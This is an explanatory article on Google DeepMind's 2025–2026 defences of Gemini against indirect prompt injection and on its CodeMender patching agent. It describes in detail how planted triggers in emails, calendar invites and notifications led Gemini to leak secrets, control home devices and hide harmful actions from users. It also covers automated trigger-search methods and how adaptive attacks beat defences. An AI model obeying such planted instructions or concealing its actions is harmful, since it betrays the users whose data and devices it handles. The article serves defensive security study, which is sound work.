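# Google DeepMind's 2025 posts on defending Gemini against prompt injection and on CodeMender

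## The 2025 posts and the security problems they address

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, develops Gemini, a family of large language models. These models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and they can now also operate other software on a user's behalf. In 2025 the laboratory published two main posts about security. The May post is about defending Gemini against attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that the model will process. The October post introduces CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs security faults in software, most of it unrelated to AI.

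### What Google published

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* laid the groundwork in January 2025. It described a framework for automated red teaming, in which software generates attacks on an AI system, refines them and measures how often they succeed. The researchers did not expect any single "silver bullet" defence to solve the problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a link post of the same title dated 29 January, named them as Google DeepMind's "Agentic AI Security Team". He found the work interesting but worried that it pointed towards building a better filter. He argued that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is close to worthless, because an attacker needs only one that gets through. Google's framework measures how the AI system responds, whether or not it has a filter, but Willison's point applies to any defence that works only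 most of the time.

In *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards*, published on 20 May 2025, Google DeepMind's Security & Privacy Research Team made its central claim about Gemini, calling Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date". The comparison is only with Google's own earlier models. The team also conceded that no model is completely immune, and said it aimed to make attacks harder and costlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by fourteen researchers, presents the technical case. It credits much of the improvement to adversarial training, in which the model is trained on successful attacks paired with the correct response.

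On 13 June, Google's GenAI Security Team published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which focused on the products around the model. The team argued that a hardened model works best with further protections around it, and listed five that it had built into the Gemini app and Google Workspace, the company's office software.

CodeMender followed on 6 October. In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) reported that the maintainers of open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes over six months. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submission. In a companion announcement, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) presented the agent as part of a wider programme. They also launched a dedicated reward scheme for outsiders who report AI flaws in Google's products, and extended the company's security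 guidance, the Secure AI Framework, to autonomous agents. They claimed more broadly that AI can give defenders a decisive advantage over attackers.

John "Four" Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice-president of security, was involved in both efforts. He is the last of the white paper's fourteen authors and co-wrote both October posts. The paper's credits list his contribution as guidance on the project's focus areas.

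Google has continued both lines of work. In April 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) described how the company keeps updating its defences as new attacks appear. In July, *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) announced that Google Cloud customers could use CodeMender, which had moved from research project to commercial product. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reported the change the next day.

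### Indirect prompt injection

Shi and colleagues illustrate the attack with an inbox. A user regularly asks Gemini to summarise and categorise unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends the user an email containing a trigger, malicious text meant to redirect the model. When the user makes the usual request, Gemini fetches the emails with a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function. The emails, including the attacker's, then join the user's request in the model's input. If the trigger works, the model produces a second tool call that forwards the private emails to the attacker, and the surrounding software carries it out. The attack happens during an ordinary request and does not require access to the user's account.

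In the white paper's notation, the decisive step is

$$y = M(\text{combine}(x_{user}, d_{priv}, x_{adv}))$$

where $M$ is the model, $x_{user}$ the user's request, $d_{priv}$ the private data, $x_{adv}$ the trigger and $y$ the model's output. The attack succeeds only if $y$ contains a correctly formed call to the function the attacker has chosen, with the private data inside it. An email to the attacker that contains the word "placeholder" instead of a passport number counts as a failure. The attacker writes $x_{adv}$ without knowing $d_{priv}$, so a good trigger has to work on conversations and mailboxes that its author has never seen.

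Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. (Google's January post attributed the term to "Kai Greshake and the NVIDIA team", but the authors gave their affiliations as Saarland University, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the firm sequire technology.) Besides sending malicious instructions by email, an attacker could put them on a web page in a form invisible to human readers, hide them in an image, or plant them in a code repository. The researchers also warned of a worm, an email that makes an AI assistant send the same instructions on to other people.

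The attack is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved emails all reach the model as one stream of text. Shi and colleagues write that current models "do not perfectly distinguish" between trusted instructions and untrusted content such as the emails. Developers can label the untrusted parts and train the model to respect the labels. But the labels are also part of the input, and the model only learns a tendency to respect them, which a well-chosen trigger may overcome.

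Telephone networks once had a similar problem. They carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a person could whistle commands into the network. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how the industry ended this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. There is a comparable remedy for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input such as the name field of a web form. Programmers now send the command and the typed value separately, so the database never treats the value as a command.

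Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, and there may not be one. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions. Developers use training and labelling to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it, so he thinks they may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He advises them to assume that an attacker can misdirect the model and to limit what it can do, for instance by withholding powerful tools while it processes a stranger's email.

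Google's researchers are more hopeful about training, but they also acknowledge its limits. Shi and colleagues cite an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully remove this kind of weakness, and in April 2026 Gavish wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one "solves" before moving on. The remaining disagreement is over how much protection training provides, which experiments can test.

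### Jailbreaks, safety and security

Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce content its developer has ruled out, such as hate speech, whereas an indirect injection makes the user the victim. The model's output in an injection may look harmless, since an action such as forwarding an email is a normal thing to ask of an assistant. Tests for offensive or dangerous content therefore miss the problem. Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow an injected command, because the model treats it as a legitimate instruction.

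They distinguish more broadly between safety, which concerns harm under normal operation, and security, which concerns the worst a deliberate adversary can do. How often a battery fails dramatically is a safety property, for example, while how easily someone can make it fail remotely is a security property. This affects how to read a test result. A system that fails once in a thousand ordinary uses may be safe enough, but an attacker who knows how to trigger that failure will trigger it every time. Formal guarantees about the worst case exist only for small models in toy settings, so a defence for a model like Gemini can make attacks harder without ruling out success.

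The terms overlap, since a jailbreak involves an adversary but targets the model's safety rules. Google still applies a version of the distinction. Kotsovinos and Flynn direct complaints about harmful content to each product's feedback button and reserve the new reward scheme for security flaws and certain kinds of abuse.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and the repair backlog

CodeMender addresses an older problem, software vulnerabilities, which are faults in a program that an attacker can exploit. A classic example is the buffer overflow. A buffer is memory that a program reserves for data, such as 64 bytes for a name. Much of the world's basic software is written in C and C++, which do not automatically check that the data fits. If the program copies in a 200-byte name without checking, the excess overwrites whatever is next in memory. *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025),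 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, lists the possible consequences as corrupted data, exposed secrets, crashes and, at worst, an attacker running code of their choice on the computer. The agencies call these defects "unforgivable" because the industry has had effective remedies for two decades, above all languages that check memory bounds automatically. They also acknowledge that rewriting old code in such languages takes significant effort.

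Overflows therefore persist in software that almost everyone uses. Popa and Flynn give the example of libwebp, an image library. An attacker exploited a buffer overflow in it as part of an attack on Apple's iOS that required no click from the victim.

An overflow of this kind resembles prompt injection in that a machine treats an attacker's data as commands. But a programmer can permanently fix a buffer overflow. A compiler can add bounds checks to a C program, and some processors can tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the separation, as David C notes. Automated repair is therefore a plausible goal for ordinary software, but not for Gemini's vulnerability to prompt injection.

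A patch is a change to the source code that fixes a fault. One line that rejects longer names might be enough to fix the 64-byte buffer. Many patches are harder to write because a program may crash far from the mistake in its code, and a careless fix can cause a regression, a failure in something that worked before.

Finding faults is easier to automate. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge amounts of random or altered input and records whatever makes it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects for free, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. The security auditor who wrote the article also warns that serious flaws can survive years of fuzzing. Fuzzing finds faults only in the code that its inputs reach. AI models now help fuzzers reach more code, and some search for flaws on their own.

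For every flaw these tools find, a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm the report, understand the cause, and write and release a patch. Google's *From finding to fixing* acknowledges that finding more vulnerabilities adds to this work, and presents CodeMender's patches as a way to reduce it. Popa and Flynn had predicted in October 2025 that humans alone would find it increasingly hard to keep up.

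Events in 2026 bore them out. Project Glasswing, a restricted programme in which the AI company Anthropic uses its Claude Mythos model to look for software flaws, produced more than 10,000 candidates of high or critical severity in its first month. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that reviewers had by then validated 1,726 of them as real, 1,094 of those as high or critical, and that maintainers had patched 97. The last figure somewhat exaggerates the shortfall, because a month is a short time for repairs. Even so, there was a backlog in confirming flaws as well as in repairing them. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that an international forum of security response teams expects about 66,000 new entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities this year,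 and that AI discovery accounts for most of the unexpected rise.

The two efforts overlap in one respect, because an agent that repairs other people's source code has to process text that strangers wrote. Greshake and colleagues listed code repositories among the places where an attacker could plant a trigger. Popa and Flynn do not discuss whether someone could attack CodeMender in this way.

### The evidence for each effort

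The most precise evidence on Gemini comes from experiments by Shi and colleagues, who measured attack success rates on successive models under fixed conditions. They tested the models without the guardrails that surround Gemini in Google's products. Outside researchers have attacked the products themselves, and in June Google thanked several of them by name, including Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair. A successful attack on a product shows that the product was vulnerable on a particular date, but not how often an average attempt would succeed.

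CodeMender's patches to open-source projects are public, so anyone can read one once they know where to look. Popa and Flynn reported a total of 72 patches and gave a few worked examples. They did not say how many patches reviewers or maintainers rejected, and they promised technical papers. Independent experiments have measured how often AI-written patches fail. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found that few repairs were both complete and harmless, but they tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on six difficult vulnerabilities, so their results apply to CodeMender only by analogy.

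## Google DeepMind's own experiments on attacking and training Gemini

Shi and colleagues tested one kind of attack, the theft of a secret that the user has mentioned in conversation, and used software to search for the triggers that most often succeed.

### The test and its measure

In the email scenario, the user has mentioned something private earlier in the conversation and now asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The model should only summarize the email. A second scenario gives the model calendar tools. The researchers had Gemini invent the conversations. In the results Google published in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the private details are made-up passport numbers.

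If $y_i$ is Gemini's output in test conversation $i$ and $d_{priv}^{(i)}$ is the secret there, the attack success rate of a trigger $x_{adv}$ over 500 conversations is

$$\text{ASR}(x_{adv}) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i \text{ sends } d_{priv}^{(i)} \text{ to the attacker}\,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the $x_{adv}$ that maximizes the rate. $x_{adv}$ has no index $i$ because its text is the same for every $i$. The researchers kept the 500 test conversations out of the search, so a trigger cannot score well just because it fits quirks of the conversations used to tune it.

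A rate of 53.6%, for instance, means that one fixed text extracted the right passport number in 268 of 500 unfamiliar conversations. The published rates are for the best trigger that each search found. That suits a security test, since an attacker would also use the best one, but the rates are not an upper limit on the risk, because someone who can try several triggers on the same target will succeed at least as often as someone limited to one. With 500 cases, the choice of conversations rarely shifts a rate by more than about four percentage points. Another run of the search might also have found a better trigger, and the effect of that luck is harder to quantify.

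### How the software searches for triggers

Google had described three of the search methods in January 2025. In Actor-Critic, a language model controlled by the attacker proposes a trigger, and the target model returns the probability that the attack would succeed. The attacker's model uses that probability to revise the trigger, and the process repeats until the trigger works across conversations.

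Beam Search starts with a blunt request to send the attacker the private information. If the target model does not comply, the software adds random tokens to the end of the request and again measures the probability that the model will make the tool call. It keeps the tokens only if the probability has risen, so the finished trigger may end in gibberish.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) began as a jailbreaking method, and Google's researchers adapted it to data theft. An attacking model writes several variants of a trigger, drops the unpromising ones and branches again by writing new variants of the rest. The attacking model writes in ordinary language and often invents a situation or a role for the target to play. The white paper adds a fourth method, Linear Generation, in which a language model also writes the triggers but without branching.

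Actor-Critic and Beam Search need the target's probability scores, which Google can read from its own model but an outsider emailing a Gemini user usually cannot. TAP needs only the text of the target's replies, so its results are a better guide to what an outsider could manage, provided the outsider can practise on the same model first.

### Eight defences under static and adaptive attack

Before turning to training, the team tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0. Some change the prompt. In-context learning adds examples of attacks and correct responses. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request, and paraphrasing rewords the text to try to break a carefully tuned trigger. A warning tells the model not to reveal private information after reading untrusted data. Other defences check inputs or outputs. A perplexity filter looks for statistically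 improbable text, such as a string of random tokens, and self-reflection has the model review its own response. The team also tried classifiers, models that sort inputs or outputs into acceptable and suspect. One of them, the user instruction classifier, checks whether the model's action fits what the user asked for.

The researchers tested each defence in two ways. In the static test, they used triggers prepared without regard to the defence. In the adaptive test, they ran the search again with the defence in place to find triggers that could get round it. The results sometimes differed widely. With Spotlighting switched on, static Actor-Critic triggers succeeded 18.0% of the time and adaptive ones 82.4%, so the static test alone would have made Spotlighting look much more effective than it was.

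The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of 24 comparisons, which covered eight defences and three search methods. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported an increase in all 16, but one was a tie. In the other eight, the adaptive attack scored lower because the new search failed to find a trigger at least as good as the old one. The static figure is the better estimate of the danger in those cases, since an adaptive attacker can always reuse the old trigger.

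The user instruction classifier performed far better than Spotlighting, with attack success at or below 3%, but the scenario may be an easy one for it. When a user asks only for a summary, almost any outgoing email is suspect. A user who asks an assistant to deal with the morning's email has authorised a much wider range of actions, and the attacker's action would be harder to detect among them. Judging the classifier for a real product would also require knowing how many legitimate actions it blocks.

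*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between static and adaptive tests of 12 recent defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team of fourteen included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but seven of them had also worked on the white paper, so the study is only partly independent support for it.

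### Training Gemini on successful attacks

Unlike prompt changes and filters, adversarial training alters the model itself. To prepare the training data, the team assembled a large set of realistic scenarios in which Gemini uses tools for someone, then ran the automated attacks to find triggers that worked in those scenarios. They paired each poisoned scenario with the response Gemini should have given, which carries out the user's original request and ignores the planted instruction. A further round of training on these pairs, called fine-tuning, made the model more likely to respond that way.

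The training examples reward Gemini for finishing the user's task, not for refusing whenever an email looks suspicious. A model that learned to refuse would keep the passport number safe, but an attacker could then stop it from summarising anyone's inbox by sending them a suspicious email.

Google introduced this training with Gemini 2.5. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* gives attack success rates for the email scenario across three generations. Pro models are larger and more capable than Flash models, and Flash-Lite is smaller still. The rates for the 1.5 models are calculated from the changes Google lists relative to them.

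| Search method | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 96.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

The white paper compares Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 in both the email and the calendar scenario, using the same three methods, and reports a 47% reduction in attack success. This figure is the average of the six drops, 47.2 percentage points, as mean attack success fell from 89.4% to 42.1%. The relative reduction is larger, at about 53%.

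But the average of the three methods understates the risk, because attackers use whichever works best. TAP still succeeded against Gemini 2.5 in 94.6% of the calendar cases. SecurityWeek illustrated the progress with the fall in TAP's success rate from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email scenario and did not mention the calendar result.

At the other extreme, Beam Search's success rate fell to as low as 0%. This is progress against one kind of attack, but it may partly reflect a weak attack method. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared TAP with GCG, which, like Beam Search, looks for effective strings of tokens but uses the model's internal gradients to guide the search. TAP did substantially better across 80 pairs of tasks, which they attribute to GCG's instability at reasonable computing budgets. Beam Search doesn't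 use gradients, so the finding does not transfer directly, but it suggests caution about treating a failed token search as proof that no effective string exists.

The team also ran a static test on the trained model, and attack success there fell from 92% to 18%. A fresh search could still defeat the model in most calendar cases, so with the static test alone the team would have wrongly concluded that training had nearly solved the problem. The team got its best result, 6.2% attack success, by adding the plain warning to the trained model's prompt. Training and the warning together worked better than either alone, which supports the argument for layering defences even within the prompt and the model.

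### How well the results support the May announcement

Google DeepMind's May post called the Gemini 2.5 family its "most secure" but gave no attack success rates. The white paper does, including one of 94.6% for a model in that family, but it has no results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The technical report added those in July. 2.5 Pro is clearly better than 1.5 Pro against all three attack methods, but its results are mixed compared with the 2.0 models. Its attack success rates under Actor-Critic and Beam Search are only a few points below those of 2.0 Flash, and under Actor-Critic it did worse than 2.0 Flash-Lite.

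Google thinks attacks on Flash-Lite succeeded less often probably because the smaller model is less capable, not because it is more resistant. For an attack to steal the passport number, the model has to follow an intricate instruction, find the right detail and compose a valid tool call, and a weak model may fail at this. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't always mean that a model is resistant, and a more capable model can be easier to exploit. Google suspects that this is why TAP's success rate rose by 16.2 points from 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash.

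Google attributes the improvement from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 to adversarial training, but the models differ in many other ways and Google did not isolate the training's effect. The step from 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, before Google added the training, lowered attack success by 28.2 points under Actor-Critic and 17.2 under Beam Search but raised it under TAP. Ordinary changes between generations can evidently raise or lower these rates substantially. The training may therefore have achieved less than the 47-point drop suggests, or more if Gemini 2.5's greater capability would otherwise have made it easier to attack. To find out, the researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one with the attack data and one without, and run the attack searches on both.

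Google DeepMind wrote that training lets Gemini "innately understand" how to handle compromised information as attacks evolve. However, the same search algorithms produced both the training attacks and the test attacks, so it is unclear whether the model learned to resist other methods. The test used new triggers and conversations but a familiar style of attack. A harder test would exclude one attack method from training and then check whether the model resisted it.

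Earlier work gives reason for doubt. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that train models on adversarial examples. For one of them, MetaSecAlign, the reported attack success rate was 2% on a static test, but their adaptive search raised it to 96%. They argue from research on image recognition that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. Training gives meaningful protection only when the attacks keep adapting to the model as it learns, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training. Google's approach is better than training once on a fixed set, because its team repeats the cycle of attack and fine-tuning. But TAP's success in the calendar scenario is hard to reconcile with an innate understanding, particularly as the team already had TAP among its methods.

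The claim that hardening did not significantly harm normal performance is less well supported. The white paper relies mainly on a leaderboard score, which can show that Gemini 2.5 is a good model overall, but not how good it would have been without the attack data. The technical report adds that, in separate automated tests, Google found failures of helpfulness in 6.6% of cases for 2.5 Flash, down from 8.1% for 2.0 Flash. This also compares two generations of model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hardening. The most likely side effect of this training is that a model taught to ignore instructions in emails might ignore them even when the user wants it to act on them, as when someone asks Gemini to book whatever a colleague's message requests. A general leaderboard or an overall helpfulness rate might not reveal such a specific problem.

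The researchers' claims are more cautious than the announcement's. Shi and colleagues say their work improves robustness to a subset of attacks, and present adversarial training as an addition to external defences. Google acknowledges in its technical report that Pro's greater capability still limits what the training can do. These statements fit the data. Gemini 2.5 was harder to attack than its predecessors by most of the team's measures, but a determined attacker with the right method could still expect to succeed.

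*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the white paper, tests newer models. It reports that the older static tests no longer distinguish between the best models, because those attacks have stopped working on them. Under a stronger adaptive attack that allowed 320 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of cases and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 1%. These rates are not comparable with those from 2025, because the attacker in the newer tests could tailor a trigger to each case and aim for any unrelated tool call, even a harmless one.

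The result also depended heavily on which model was attacking. Within 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every case when the attacker was one of three older Flash models, but in only 87% when the attacker was another copy of Argon. A model that looks secure on release may therefore become easier to break as better attacking models appear. Kurakin and colleagues advise developers not to rely only on hardening the model.

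## Defences in Gemini products and what outside researchers found

Google adds other protections to the trained model when people use Gemini in Gmail or on a phone. Some outside researchers have attacked these products, and others have attacked the models with the added protections switched off. Only attacks on the products can show whether those protections work, but testing the models without them makes it easier to compare Gemini with its rivals.

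### Five protections around the model

The five defences that Google described in June 2025 act at different points in a request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message contains a trigger. Content classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, first scan the retrieved emails and files for malicious instructions. Google built them from a catalogue of attacks that outside researchers helped compile. The product removes any items that look malicious and Gemini works with the rest, but if everything looks malicious, the product blocks the response. Google was still rolling out the classifiers when it published the post.

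A trigger that gets past the classifiers reaches a model that Google has trained to ignore it. The product also places security instructions around the retrieved text, telling Gemini to stick to the user's task, a technique Google calls "security thought reinforcement". These instructions resemble the plain warning that Shi and colleagues added to the trained model's prompt to get their best result.

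Other defences limit the damage if the trigger works anyway. Gemini does not display images from external addresses, because an attacker can hide stolen data in an image's web address, and displaying the image sends that address to the attacker's server without a click from the user. Gemini also replaces suspicious links with a notice and asks the user to confirm risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. When a defence has stopped an attack, Gemini notifies the user and links to an explanation, which may help the user recognise another attack.

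Blocking external images is a fixed rule in ordinary software, so the image does not load however persuasive the trigger is. The classifiers and the added instructions depend on how a model responds to text, and an attacker may find wording that defeats them. Google published no success rates for the five defences, separately or together. Multiplying the defences' individual miss rates would not give their combined effect, because an attacker will search for triggers that pass several defences at once. Two defences that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred only if their failures were unrelated.

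### CaMeL and the case for fixed rules

In a separate Google DeepMind project, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues assumed that attackers would sometimes fool the model, and designed CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") to limit what could happen next. They presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Four of the ten authors also worked on the white paper about training Gemini.

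Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates CaMeL's design with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. One language model, which sees only the user's request, turns it into a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no tools. Malicious instructions in the email therefore cannot add a step to the program or call a function.

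The CaMeL researchers pointed out that in the two-model design Willison proposed in 2023, the attacker might still get the second model to return the wrong address. To fix this, they run the program in a custom interpreter that records where each value came from. Because the address came from an email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A rule can then allow the message only if the user already trusts the recipient, or else ask the user to approve it. Unlike labels in a prompt, these records are kept outside both models, so the wording of an email cannot stop the software from applying them.

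CaMeL restricts actions but does not ensure that the second model's output is accurate, so a hostile email could still distort a summary of its contents. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and users who must approve too many actions may start approving everything.

Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that did not simply add more AI. In June 2025, Google's Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive published a broader plan for securing AI agents. It combines adversarial training and classifiers with a policy engine that applies fixed rules to each action, such as blocking any purchase over $500 and asking the user about those between $100 and $500. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, welcomed the policy engine but struggled to see why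 defences that offer no guarantees were worth adding. Díaz and colleagues agree that such defences cannot guarantee safety and need fixed rules alongside them.

Willison's objection is strongest where one successful attack does lasting damage and the attacker can easily try again, as with email theft. But fixed rules are hard to write for a general assistant, because users legitimately want many of the same actions as an attacker, such as emailing a new contact. Filters can make the rules more workable. If they stop most attacks, users see fewer confirmation requests and are more likely to read each one.

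### The calendar-invitation study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, all of which were already in use. They ran the attacks on their own accounts. The main entry points were the title of a calendar invitation and the subject line of an email. An attacker needed to know only the victim's email address, and the victim had to do something routine, such as asking Gemini about upcoming meetings. Stricter calendar settings could keep out invitations from strangers, but the researchers expected most people to keep the default settings.

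They analysed 14 scenarios in five classes:

| Threat class | Effect on the user and risk rating |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Offensive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation that persists between sessions (low) |
| Tool misuse | Deleted or added calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opened windows (critical), boiler switched on (high), lights switched on (high) |
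| Automatic app invocation | File download (medium), location revealed (high), video streamed from the phone (critical), meeting details stolen (very high), emails stolen (critical), a worm (critical) |

Nassi and colleagues reported that 73% of the threats they chose to analyse were rated high to critical, although their list gives ten out of 14, or 71%. This percentage is not a success rate. They showed that attacks could work but did not report how often. They presented phishing and the worm as extensions of other demonstrations, and for disinformation they cited an earlier researcher's attack.

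Each rating combines the harm a threat could do with its likelihood. To estimate likelihood, the researchers scored six factors from 0 to 3 and took the average. The factors are the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the user has to do. On their definitions, a typical attack scores

$$\frac{3+2+2+3+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

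which counts as "very likely". They then proposed a set of mitigations, including stricter separation between the assistant's components and user confirmation of actions that follow from outside data. With these in place, they scored the attacks at

$$\frac{1+1+0+0+3+2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

or "unlikely", and every threat fell to medium risk or below.

The lower rating is the researchers' judgement; they did not repeat the attacks against a product with these mitigations. They assumed that an attacker would need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. If preparation took under a month, the likelihood score would rise to 1.33, above the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely", and six threats, including the theft of emails, would return to high risk. The proposed mitigations only partly overlap with those Google deployed,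 so the lower rating does not measure the effect of Google's fixes.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In a reply printed in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's products. Google still gave the fixes high priority. It required user confirmation for more kinds of sensitive action, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a content classifier. It then reran the original attacks and many variations, and said the tests confirmed the defences were robust, but gave no figures.

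Nassi and colleagues report that when they ran their attacks, the five defences in Google's June post were either not deployed or ineffective. The assistants they attacked used models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, so the study does not test Google's claim about Gemini 2.5.

### New entry points after the fixes

Yair later tried to get around the fixes. He reports in SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) that the earlier technique for triggering actions now failed every time, which is outside evidence that Google had stopped the known attack. But he found a new entry point in notifications from messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. He could use them to control home devices and stream video from a victim's phone again. He could also plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory and make the assistant announce fake messages that seemed to come from the victim's real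 contacts.

The new attack also got past a check for user consent, because the victim unknowingly approved the action by saying "yes". Yair reported the problem on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks he described. SafeBreach does not name the Gemini model involved, so it is unclear whether the attack got past the training that Google introduced with Gemini 2.5.

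Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes attacks through other entry points, namely computer logs that Gemini summarised and a user's search history. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack on a Google tool that runs Gemini automatically on software projects hosted on GitHub. The attack started from a public GitHub issue, the kind of post people use to report bugs, and gave the researchers editing rights over a Google Cloud project. It relied on a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools, so even fixed rules help only if developers implement them correctly.

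In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) argued from the calendar study that there are infinitely many possible injections and no way to block them as a class with current models. The later attacks on Gemini are consistent with his view, but Google's fixes still had value because they forced Yair to find a different attack.

Google now treats defence against prompt injection as continuous maintenance. Gavish explained in April 2026 that the company gathers attacks from its own testers, automated searches, its bug bounty programme and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, generate variants and use them to retrain the classifiers and harden Gemini. In urgent cases, they can avoid waiting for a retrained model by changing the settings of a central policy engine, which controls things such as links, confirmations and sequences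 of tool calls. The engine applies fixed rules of the kind Willison favours, but Gavish does not describe anything like CaMeL's record of where every value came from.

Google measures an improvement by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and off. This isolates the effect of a single defence, which the comparisons between generations of Gemini could not do. Gavish wrote that hardening had reduced attack success but again published no rates. The simulated attacks are also variants of ones Google already knows about, so even good results would leave doubt about whether the defence works against a new entry point like the one Yair found.

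### The 2026 competition

In March 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of a public competition to attack AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of these attempts succeeded. In most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply did not reveal this to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

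The requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also met the conditions for hiding the attack. It did worst when operating a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it called tools. Shi and colleagues had tested Flash models with email and calendar tools, so their experiments could not have revealed this weakness. Even without the computer tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked last, though by a smaller margin.

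These rates do not measure the risk to someone using Gemini in Gmail. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker rarely has. But the competition also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro without Google's product defences, because the organisers excluded filters and guardrails and asked companies to switch off any that ran by default.

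Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition and advised on its design. Staff from OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes also co-wrote the paper, but nobody from Google did. This is a reason for some caution, but Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced a similar number of attackers. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with its reasoning mode on, while most of the other models had theirs off. That probably did not hurt its score, since another model, Kimi K2, resisted more attacks with reasoning than without it.

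The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that more capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the competition and the easiest to attack.

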